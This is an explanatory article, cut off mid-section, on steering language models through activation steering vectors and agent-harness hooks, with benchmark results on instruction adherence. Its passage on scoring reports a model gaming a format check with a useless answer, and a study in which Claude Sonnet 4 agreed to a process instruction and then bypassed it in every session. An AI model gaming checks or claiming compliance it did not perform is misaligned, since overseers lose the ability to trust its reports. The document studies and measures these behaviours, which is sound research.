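# Steering hooks for language models: how they work and where instruction adherence breaks down

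## What a steering hook is and what it is meant to fix

A steering hook is code that a developer attaches at a fixed point in a running language model system. The code runs each time the system reaches that point and changes what happens next so that the output or action follows an instruction. Some steering hooks sit inside the model and edit the numbers it uses to compute each piece of text. Others sit in the software around the model and inspect the actions it requests. Developers use both because language models follow written instructions only most of the time, which isn't reliable enough for many purposes.

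Suppose a shop gives its customer-service assistant the instruction "answer in JSON and never issue a refund before checking the order". JSON is a text format, built from braces, quotation marks and named fields, that other programs can read. Whether the assistant follows the JSON rule depends on the exact text of its reply, and even a friendly "Sure, here you go" before the opening brace breaks it. This rule needs a device that shifts the text as the model produces it. The refund rule concerns the sequence of two actions, and the wording of the reply can't establish whether the assistant looked up the order before issuing the refund. That rule needs a device that can detect a refund before it is issued and hold it until a look-up is on record.

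### Inside the model: activation hooks

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer calculates new numbers and adds them to those already in the list instead of replacing them. The running total is called the residual stream. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the hidden state of each token, the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.

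A forward pass is one trip through all the model's layers, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

The word "hook" comes from ordinary programming. A developer writes a function, known as a callback, and registers it with a program, which calls it whenever a named event occurs. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, the event can be a layer finishing its calculation. According to the documentation of *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, PyTorch calls the hook every time a component has computed an output, and if the hook returns a new value, that value replaces the output. The rest of the forward pass then runs on the replacement.

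An activation hook is a steering hook that edits the model's internal values while it computes a token. To steer a model toward JSON output, Stolfo and colleagues gave it the same requests with and without a phrase asking for valid JSON, and averaged the difference in the residual stream. This average is a steering vector, a direction associated with the instruction. They then added the vector at a single layer, for every token, while the model answered new requests. They tested the method on three kinds of instruction (output format, length, and words to include or avoid) in four small open models, the largest with nine billion parameters.

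A fixed vector of this kind probably can't enforce the refund rule, because the rule depends on whether the assistant has checked the order, and the edit is the same either way. A direction that made refund requests less likely would do so after the check as well as before it.

### Around the model: agent hooks

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and acts on what it writes. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes this loop as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes a reasoning step and then a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and its inputs in a declared format. The software runs the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished or stuck.

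The shop's assistant might have one tool that looks up an order by its number and another that issues a refund. The model only emits tokens that form a request, and separate software, called the harness, controls what happens to that request. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness broadly as the layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries, execution loops and feedback channels.

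An agent hook runs between the request and its execution. Zhu and colleagues describe a hook as "a callback registered against a named lifecycle event", and their events include the start of a task, the moments before and after a tool call, and an error. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the event before a tool call is called PreToolUse. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the harness passes the hook the tool's name and inputs, and the hook can deny the call and send a reason back to the model.

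Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, uses the term "steering handler" for the function or second model that makes the decision. Before a tool call, the handler can return Proceed, which lets the call run; Guide, which cancels it and sends the model a correction; or Interrupt, which pauses for a human. After a model response, the handler can only accept the response or discard it and ask for another. It can also consult a tool ledger, a record of every past call with its inputs, timing and result.

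With a ledger, the refund rule can be written as a short piece of code. When the model requests a refund, the handler searches the ledger for a successful look-up of the same order number. If it finds none, it cancels the call and prompts the model to check the order first. The handler has to match the order number because otherwise it would allow a refund on one order after the model had looked up a different one.

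An agent hook can also enforce the JSON rule, though it is less suited to this than a steering hook. It can run a JSON parser on the finished reply, discard a reply that fails and request a new one. But it acts only after the model has written the whole reply, and each rejected reply requires another generation.

| | Activation hook | Agent hook |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The residual stream of each token at chosen layers | A pending tool call or a finished reply, often with the tool ledger |
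| What it can change | The internal values, and through them the probabilities of the next tokens | Whether the call runs or the reply goes out; it can also return a correction |
| Which instructions suit it | Format, length, words to include or avoid | Forbidden actions, and conditions that must hold before an action |
| Who can install it | Whoever runs the model's weights | Whoever controls the harness, even if another company runs the model |

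The access requirement in the last row often determines whether a developer can use a method at all, however well it works. An activation hook needs access to the model's weights, its learned numbers, while the model is running. A customer who uses a model over the internet only sends and receives text, and has no such access unless the provider grants it. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* presents access to a model's internals as part of the extra control that downloadable weights give. Even with that access, the serving software can prevent steering. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that vLLM, a major open-source library for running models, limits what a developer can program on the internal states, and that this rules out steering the activations.

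### Why a prompt gives no guarantee

The obvious approach is to write both halves of the rule into the prompt, which takes almost no effort and often works. The model receives the instruction as tokens, in the same stream as the customer's question and the results of earlier tool calls, and these tokens shift the probabilities of what comes next. No separate mechanism in the forward pass compares the output with the instruction and rejects a mismatch, so the model follows the instruction only with some probability, though that probability may be high.

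Developers can write a project's rules for Claude Code in an instruction file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code gives the file's content to the model as a user message, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or conflict. If two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. For anything that must happen at a specific point, such as before every commit, Anthropic tells developers to write a hook, which applies regardless of what the model does.

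Small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to follow an instruction. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though a prompt writer would consider these essentially the same instruction.

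The harness guarantees only that a hook runs when its event occurs, even if the hook's check is badly written. Some rules can't be written as fixed code because they require judgement. For these, Anthropic lets a hook send the question to a Claude model, which returns a verdict. The harness still runs the hook every time, but the model's verdict is sometimes wrong.

### How researchers score adherence

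Instruction adherence is the share of cases in which a model's output or action satisfies a stated instruction, according to a stated check. The definition includes the check because different checks give different shares for the same model.

The most influential way to check whether a model followed an instruction is with a short program. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that code can verify, such as "Answer with at least 400 words" or a requirement for JSON output. They added one to three of these instructions to a simple request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

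Each response receives a strict and a loose score. The strict score applies the check to the response as it stands. This produces some unfair failures: if the instruction demands a closing line and the model puts that line in bold, a plain comparison of strings finds no match. For the loose score Zhou and colleagues defined three edits, namely removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, removing the first line and removing the last line. Applying every combination of the three, including none of them, gives eight versions of the response, and the response passes if any version does:

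loose(response, instruction) = 1 if check(versionₜ(response), instruction) = 1 for at least one t from 1 to 8, and 0 otherwise.

Valid JSON under a line reading "Sure, here it is:" fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The strict score is the relevant one for the shop's assistant because a program expecting JSON would crash on the extra line, even though a person would forgive it. Loose scoring can also wrongly pass an answer that is over a word limit, because removing the first line can bring it under the limit.

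Zhou and colleagues also scored adherence in two ways. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction.

| IFEval accuracy in 2023 (%) | Instruction level, strict | Prompt level, strict | Instruction level, loose | Prompt level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.57 | 76.89 | 85.37 | 79.30 |
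| PaLM 2 S | 55.76 | 43.07 | 59.11 | 46.95 |

So the same GPT-4 responses can score from 77 to 85 percent, depending on which of the four IFEval scores is used. A claim that a hook "raises IFEval accuracy by five points" means little unless the reader knows which score it refers to.

A program can give full credit to a bad answer because it checks only what its author wrote into it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from IFBench, a later benchmark in the same style. DeepSeek V4 Pro, told to include exactly five numbers in its answer to a question, returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Three language models acting as judges rated that answer 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer to the question without the constraint. Among the current models in the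 comparison, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Steering risks the same problem, since an edit strong enough to force the format may spoil the content. Stolfo and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about each request and answer them for each response.

An LLM judge of this kind, a language model that decides whether an output or action satisfies a rule, is also the usual way to check instructions such as "write with a funny tone", which no simple program can test. Yoon and colleagues, who used LLM judges themselves, list the drawbacks as cost, subjectivity and sensitivity to the choice of evaluator.

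Neither method can show whether the refund rule was followed if it looks only at the reply. "I checked the order and issued your refund" reads the same whether or not the look-up took place. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) separates outcome instructions, which describe the result, from process instructions, which prescribe the method, and scores process instructions from the log of tool calls. Told to open each file individually, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and then bypassed the instruction in every one. Nine people who read only the text of fifteen compliant sessions recognised none of them as compliant. This is a single-author preprint on models that have since been superseded, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. When Shin removed the tools that made a shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0 to 75 percent. Whatever the exact percentages, there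 is reason to read the log, because the harness writes it as it carries out each call, while the model writes the reply and can report a call that never happened.

### From one step to a whole task

Most published compliance rates are for a single response or action, but an agent's task may take dozens of steps. If each step complies with probability p, and steps fail independently, then all n steps comply with probability pⁿ. At 98 percent per step, the probability that every step complies is about 82 percent for ten steps and 55 percent for thirty. Strands Agents offers its hooks for tasks of thirty steps or more. To get ten steps right 99 percent of the time, an agent needs to comply about 99.9 percent of the time on each step.

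The ten-step example assumes that failures are independent, but real failures may cluster. If every failure fell in the same 2 percent of tasks, the whole-task success rate would stay at 98 percent. If no two failures fell in the same task, it would drop to 80 percent. The rate calculated by assuming independence is close to the bottom of that range.

Dong and colleagues provide a rough measure of how failures cluster, although they tested ten versions of one request rather than ten steps of a task. They added nine variants to each IFEval prompt, some reworded, others with an extra harmless constraint or a changed number or setting, and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts and 78.4 percent of the sets. If it had passed every variant at the original rate, with independent failures, it would have passed about 66 percent of the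 sets. Its failures do seem to cluster on certain requests, but it still failed more than a fifth of the sets.

An agent hook with a correct, fixed check removes its rule from this multiplication. If such hooks guarantee five of the ten steps, only the other five depend on the model, and the whole-task figure rises from 82 to about 90 percent.

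## How an instruction is turned into a steering vector

An activation hook offers no such guarantee, because it only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens. The vector it adds largely determines which tokens become more likely and by how much. Researchers often compare later methods with the one that Stolfo and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. That method uses example prompts and a little arithmetic, and requires no training.

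### From paired prompts to a direction

The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without the phrase "ensuring the output is valid JSON". Any difference between the model's internal states on the two prompts should therefore come from the instruction. To produce many pairs, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the instructions from the IFEval prompts, then attach every format instruction to every bare request. They removed the combinations that appear in the test, which left about 450 examples per instruction.

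The method runs the model on both prompts in a pair and records the residual stream at the last token of each. In a chat model, this token usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed markers that software places around each message, and it opens the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to compute the start of the reply. Both prompts end with the same marker, so a different final token can't explain the difference between the two recorded states.

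Suppose there are N pairs. Write xᵢ for the state at some layer on the bare request and xᵢ⁺ for the state at the same layer on the request with the instruction. Then:

v = (1/N) × Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

u = v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, gives a unit vector u, which has length 1 and the same direction as v. Researchers call v a difference-in-means vector, because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from the other. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the two sets of prompts need not match request for request. Matching them is still worthwhile, because if one set contained more football questions than the other, the direction would partly represent football.

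A real residual stream has thousands of numbers per token, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Take three invented requests:

| Request | State without the instruction | State with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (5, 2) | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, 5) | (2, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Mean | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

The mean difference (3, 4) has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8).

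A model's last step multiplies its final state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A researcher can quickly see what a steering vector contains by applying the same matrix to it. When Stolfo and colleagues did this with vectors from Phi-3, the JSON vector gave high scores to an opening brace and "json", and the German vector to "die" and "im". The Urdu vector gave high scores to "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with Urdu but aren't Urdu words. So the average seems to include associations of an instruction as well as the instruction itself.

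### How far to move the state

The direction still needs a steering strength. For format instructions the recipe sets it separately for each token, by measuring how far the token's state already lies along u. This measure is the projection, which one gets by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The target z̄ is the average projection of the prompts that contained the instruction. For a new state x′, the strength and the edited state are:

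c = z̄ − x′·u

x̃′ = x′ + c × u

In the invented example, the three instructed states project to 4.6, 4.0 and 6.4, so the target is their mean, 5. Suppose a token's state is (2, 1) while the model answers a new request. Its projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so c = 5 − 2 = 3. The hook adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the new state is (3.8, 3.4), which projects to 5.

A state of (6, 3) has a projection of 6 onto u, which is above the target of 5, so c is −1 and the hook moves the state to (5.4, 2.2). The formula can therefore lower a state's projection as well as raise it, and it doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to u. It also gives every token the same projection, whatever the token's role in the sentence, an assumption that later methods dropped.

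Stolfo and colleagues made this edit at every token position because earlier research found that models follow an instruction less closely as they write more.

For length, they set the strength c by hand instead of using the formula, because a response can be more or less brief. For single words, the calculated strength was sometimes too weak to change the output at all, especially in Gemma 2 2B, so they tried several values around it. In Phi-3 at layer 28, for instance, the formula gave about 52 on average, and they tested values from 40 to 100.

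### Choosing the layer

The calculation yields a different vector at every layer but doesn't show which one to use. To choose a layer, Stolfo and colleagues steered at each candidate layer on 96 held-out prompts, eight for each format instruction, and scored the replies with IFEval's checking code.

To catch replies that pass the check but are useless, they added a test based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The test rejects text with very low perplexity, because steering too strongly tends to make the model repeat the same words, which makes the text easy to predict. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. If even one reply at a given layer fell below the threshold (2.5 for format instructions, 4 for words), they excluded that layer. They then chose the remaining layer with the highest adherence, or applied no steering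 if none beat the unsteered model.

This last rule often applied. When the prompt contained no written instruction, no layer improved JSON output in three of the four models. When the instruction was to give the answer a title in double angle brackets, the vector sometimes made the model write "<<<" and little else. The perplexity test also does not detect factual errors, since a false sentence can be fluent. For example, when steered towards a format, Phi-3 listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original thirteen colonies.

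### What the vectors achieved

The four models were Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. All of them date from 2023 or 2024 and are tiny by current standards, so the results are best read as history. The main test used 163 IFEval prompts about format and the loose score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the scores model by model and add a rerun of the original code:

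| Format adherence (%) | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Steering only, original result | 30.1 | 30.1 | 14.1 | 28.9 |
| Steering only, rerun | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Written instruction only | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Both, original result | 78.6 | 76.1 | 63.7 | 86.6 |
| Both, rerun | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 88.7 |

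Stolfo and colleagues summarise the first comparison as a rise from about 10 to about 30 percent, which is fair for three models but overstates the rise for Mistral. The initial 10 percent is luck, because a reply may contain no commas even when nobody asked for that. The rise shows that the vector carries information about the instruction, but writing the instruction down worked far better in every model. Adding steering to the written instruction brought a noticeable gain in two of the four models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B.

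Replies lost some quality as their format improved, though steering was not the only cause. In the rerun, an LLM judge rated the coherence of Phi-3's replies at 92.4 out of 100 with neither steering nor a written instruction, 86.5 with steering alone, 84.6 with the written instruction alone and 79.3 with both. A method by Heyman and Vandeputte that learns how strongly to steer each token has since outperformed this recipe. It reached 55 to 66 percent on the same four models without a written instruction, also by editing a single layer.

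Results differed widely between instructions, which the averages don't show. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B followed capitalization rules more often with the vector alone than with the written rule alone. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found the same in Gemma 2 9B, where a difference-in-means vector produced all-lowercase replies 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for the written instruction.

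The two studies disagree on JSON. Xie reports a score of 97.6 percent for Gemma 2 9B without any written instruction, but this is one of the models in which Stolfo and colleagues found no layer that helped. Xie used a fixed strength instead of the formula, and may have used a layer that the earlier search did not try. The scoring may also matter, because all of Xie's steered replies began with the word "fastjson", which a strict check would reject. Xie's result comes from a single run, and neither result deserves much weight until someone reproduces it.

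For length, Stolfo and colleagues built one vector from phrases such as "Be concise" and then varied the strength. They asked Phi-3 for a movie plot involving dreams, fist fighting and a superpower:

| Steering strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The word count falls with each increase in strength, but no formula gives the strength needed for a particular number of sentences. The vector was more useful when combined with a written limit, which set the number of sentences while the vector pushed the model towards brevity in general. For each maximum from one to five sentences, adding the same vector at strength 20 raised adherence.

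Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 to follow two instructions at once, such as writing in lowercase and avoiding a particular word, and adherence to both improved. They added each vector at its own layer because earlier attempts to merge several vectors into one had mostly failed. They expect problems when the instructions conflict.

They also applied vectors from instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models. A base model is the same model before it is trained to follow instructions, when it has only learned to continue text. Vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B improved adherence in the base versions, and in the 2B model they did better than vectors computed on the base model itself. This presumably works because instruction tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a direction keeps roughly the same meaning. They left transfer between models of different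 sizes or designs for future work.

### Why "do not use this word" produced the word

For instructions that ban a word, Stolfo and colleagues first used the method unchanged. They paired requests with and without a sentence such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" and averaged the differences. The banned words were often among the tokens that scored highest under the resulting vectors. The top tokens for the vector meant to avoid "books" were forms of "book", and those for the vector meant to avoid "fish" included "fish" and "marine". Adding such a vector made the banned word more likely.

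This is probably because the prompt with the ban in each pair both prohibits the word and mentions it, while its partner does neither. The average includes both differences, and the mention can easily outweigh the prohibition. It doesn't always, since the vector for avoiding "adult" favoured "youth" and "children" rather than "adult".

The fix was to build a vector for including the word and subtract it. On held-out prompts, subtracting this vector gave higher adherence than adding the exclusion vector and damaged the text less. In one test, the prompt was about documentation in SAP, a business software package, and banned the word "step". With the written ban alone, the model still referred to "these steps", but with the vector subtracted it wrote "this comprehensive guide".

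Written bans have a similar but milder weakness. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious answer and an instruction not to use it. The ban raised the probability of the banned word in 27 percent of the prompts where it failed and 13 percent of those where it succeeded. So naming a word can backfire, but in most failures the ban lowered the word's probability, just not by enough. The paper is a single-author preprint and covers only one model.

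Steering may be a poor way to ban words, even when the vector points in the right direction. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones. On 194 Italian cards, the model followed the rules 34.0 percent of the time when it wasn't given the forbidden words. Steering away from those words raised this to 55.7 percent. Listing them in the prompt gave 91.2 percent, and blocking their tokens during generation gave 96 to 98 percent.

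The comparison tests the subtraction method only indirectly, because Candussio and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal states into many simpler features, and averaged the directions for all the words on a card. The steered descriptions had one advantage over the prompted ones, in that another run of Gemma identified the target word from them more often. Still, anyone who can install an activation hook can normally block tokens too, which is the better choice for a plain list of banned words.

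### What an average cannot hold

Another IFEval instruction requires the reply to end with an exact sentence that changes from prompt to prompt, such as "Hope you agree with me" or an offer of further help. Stolfo and colleagues think their vector failed here because it averages over all these cases.

Suppose the difference for each pair is the sum of a shared part s, roughly "finish with the required sentence", and a part eᵢ specific to that pair's sentence. The average over N pairs is then s plus the average of the eᵢ. If the sentences have little in common, the eᵢ mostly cancel out, and what remains of them is a blend of all the endings that matches no single request.

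Pham and colleagues state that a difference-in-means vector captures only a difference between averages. If an instruction moved half of the states by +2 along some direction and the other half by −2, the mean difference would be zero, even though the instruction had changed every state.

The measurements by Stolfo and colleagues fit this account. When they plotted the individual differences from Phi-3, those for "no commas" and for JSON formed tight clusters, while those for the required ending were scattered. Without a written instruction, steering did not help with the ending at any layer in any of the four models. When the prompt included the instruction, the layer search found an improvement in three of them. As with sentence limits, the prompt specifies the detail and the vector strengthens its effect. If the shop wanted every reply to end with the customer's order number, a fixed vector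 could at best reinforce a written rule.

### Which internal states to build from

Stolfo and colleagues read the states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Other researchers collect texts that already show the desired behaviour and average the model's states over them. To make a model use emojis, for example, they would run it on answers full of emojis. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) compared these options while keeping the later steps the same. It tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on 20 target behaviours, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. An answer counted as a success only if an LLM judge found that it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

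| Text from which the states come | Success, last token only | Success, average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

With the same kind of edit, the best source succeeds more than twice as often as the worst. The target behaviour is most plainly visible in the worst source. These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a developer would get from one setting chosen in advance. But the ranking held up when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and scored them on another. In that test, vectors from the last token of the prompt beat vectors from the averaged answer by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

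Their explanation relies on "execution-boundary states", the states just before the model produces or continues the target behaviour. A state just before the word "dog" has to contain whatever makes "dog" the likely next word, and a steering vector needs to reproduce this. A state after "dog" records that the word has appeared.

To test the idea, they wrote prompts that stop at the boundary. A prompt for dogs has an instruction to write about dogs, three example exchanges that mention a dog, and an unfinished reply: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Vectors from the last token of these prompts succeeded more often than those from the plain prompts in all three models, at rates of 38.9 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 62.5 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 64.0 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

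A cleaner test used 16 tasks that each have a single short answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". Once the model has written "small", the task is complete. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors taken from text that contained it.

This also suggests why averaging over finished answers works at all for style. In the middle of an emoji-filled answer, the model is about to write the next emoji, so many of the states in the average are boundary states. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing the boundary direction from vectors built on both prompts and answers. The success rate fell from 52.1 to 30.5 percent in Gemma, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent in Qwen and from 23.1 to 14.9 percent in Llama.

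A boundary state contains a good deal besides the target, however. After "I feel less stressed with my", any model is preparing a noun that fits the sentence, whether or not anyone has mentioned dogs. Ye and colleagues remove this shared part with tail subtraction. They run the model a second time on the tail alone, meaning the final question and the unfinished reply, without the instruction and the examples. Then they subtract:

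boundary signal = state(full prompt) − state(tail only)

The averages of these differences are the new steering vectors. The shared part turned out to be large. In Gemma and Qwen the full state and the tail state had cosine similarities of 0.77 and 0.82, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In Llama the figure was 0.55. Ye and colleagues compared tail subtraction with a plain average of the target states, and with the usual contrast, which subtracts states from prompts for neutral or opposite behaviour:

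| Success with averaged vectors (%) | Target states only | Minus contrasting prompts | Minus matching tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8 | 60.1 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 34.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 | 58.4 | 72.5 |

The recipe of Stolfo and colleagues already includes much of this. They read the state just before the reply begins and subtract the state for the same request without the instruction, which amounts to a matching tail. The newer work adds the set of examples and the half-written reply, which bring the model closer to the moment when it acts on the instruction. Nobody in these studies tested those additions on IFEval's format rules, so the idea that they would raise the 30 percent is still a guess. An emoji-heavy style is the closest thing to a format among the 20 behaviours.

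"The last token of the prompt" is also imprecise, because a template can end with several markers, and the choice among them strongly affects how well steering works. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. They built vectors from each of the four template tokens that end every prompt, keeping everything else the same. Average success rates for the first to fourth tokens were 61, 27, 49 and 40 percent, so the last token ranked third. For fears, the first token succeeded about 75 percent of the time and the other three about 10 percent, but for moods the third token reached 99 percent and the first 73 percent.

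Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the average to 78 percent by choosing, at each layer, the token that drew most heavily on the instruction. They measured this with the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of template tokens differs from model to model, which can change the best position. A developer who applies the method to a new model therefore has to search for the reading position as well as the layer.

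## Where a fixed steering vector fails

A fixed steering vector can give bad results even when a developer takes it from the best position and adds it at the best layer. It has one direction and usually one strength, so the hook makes the same edit whether a request needs a large push, a small one or none. The format recipe of Stolfo and colleagues calculates a strength for each token, but it still uses the same direction and target for every request.

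### Oversteering

Oversteering is steering so strong that the text loses fluency, accuracy or relevance. This probably happens because a model's later layers have only learned to process the kinds of state that its earlier layers produce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models these ordinary states as points on or near a manifold, a surface inside the much larger space of possible states. A steering vector moves a state in a straight line, so stronger steering tends to take it further from the surface. The paper assumes that the remaining layers decode a state less reliably the further it is from the surface.

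*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often needs to be about as long as the state it modifies, or longer. If the two have equal length and lie at right angles, adding them turns the state by 45 degrees and makes it 41 percent longer. The paper also gives some evidence for the manifold account. A second model, trained on ordinary states, moved the steered states of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model back towards the manifold. This improved the trade-off between fluency and expression of the target concept, which suggests that much of the damage comes from leaving the manifold rather than from the concept itself.

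As steering gets stronger, text quality usually starts to fall before adherence does. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and other traits. Expression of the trait rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined, presumably because garbled text can't express a persona. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Expression of a few formatting and style traits kept rising with strength, but coherence fell for those too.

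A high adherence score can hide this damage. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, gave a model school maths problems along with a rule about the format of the answer, and scored the format and the answer separately:

| | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| With PASTA | 99.2 | 48.1 |
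| With SpotLight | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| Written instruction and worked examples | 98.9 | 87.1 |

PASTA and SpotLight change the attention weights instead of adding a fixed vector, so the model draws more on the instruction and less on the rest of the prompt, which here includes the maths problem. Like a fixed vector, they improved the format but lowered accuracy, so both would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the format. Adding worked examples to the prompt corrected the format without reducing accuracy.

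The number of edited tokens matters as well as the steering strength. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a hook steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language at a varying share of token positions. Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with that share and were near their highest when the hook edited every token, as the format recipe does.

Moderate steering can reduce fluency only slightly. In one test in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o rated the fluency of unsteered replies at 4.16 out of 5 and steered replies at 3.98. But GPT-4o was told to ignore content, so this result doesn't show whether the steered replies were still correct.

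### One vector, different inputs

A strength that suits the average request can be wrong for a particular one, and sometimes the direction is wrong too. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both long out of date. For each question they compared the scores that the model gave to the two options just before answering:

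m = score(target option) − score(other option)

They then varied the multiplier on the steering vector from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m. The slope of this line is the steerability. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the target.

Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. Averaging the slopes hides this. If the slope is +3 on six questions and −2 on four, the average is +1 and the vector appears to work. The share of negative slopes is not the share of wrong answers, because an option with a large lead can lose some of it and still be the model's answer.

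Part of the variation came from whether the target option was A or B. Steering worked better with A in some datasets and with B in others, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the target's letter, which should have kept the vector from favouring either one. The vectors also tended to weaken when the system or user prompt changed, although most of those that worked on the original prompts still had some effect.

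The way Tan and colleagues built their vectors may have made the results more uneven. They took the model's states at the answer letter, when the answer was already in the input. Ye and colleagues have since found that states from just before an answer make much better vectors. Nobody has repeated the tests on the 40 datasets with such vectors, so it isn't clear how much of the unevenness would remain.

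In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for properties of the training data that predict which behaviours a vector will steer badly. The thesis covers 36 similar datasets and again uses Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired states pointed in similar directions, and when the states with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. The required closing sentence in the test by Stolfo and colleagues, with its scattered differences, fits this pattern. A developer can calculate both properties before steering any replies.

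Changing the wording of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering failure can be predicted early from a model's internal states. They sorted steered replies into three groups. An under-steered reply answers the prompt but lacks the target concept, a successful reply answers the prompt and includes the concept, and an over-steered reply no longer answers the prompt coherently. For example, when the target was to use emojis, an over-steered reply contained only emojis.

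They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and steered three small models at many strengths, using either a difference-in-means vector or one from a linear classifier. This produced 1.4 million replies, which GPT-5-nano labelled. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600. As strength rose, under-steering fell, over-steering rose, and success first rose and then fell. These are the success rates for difference-in-means vectors:

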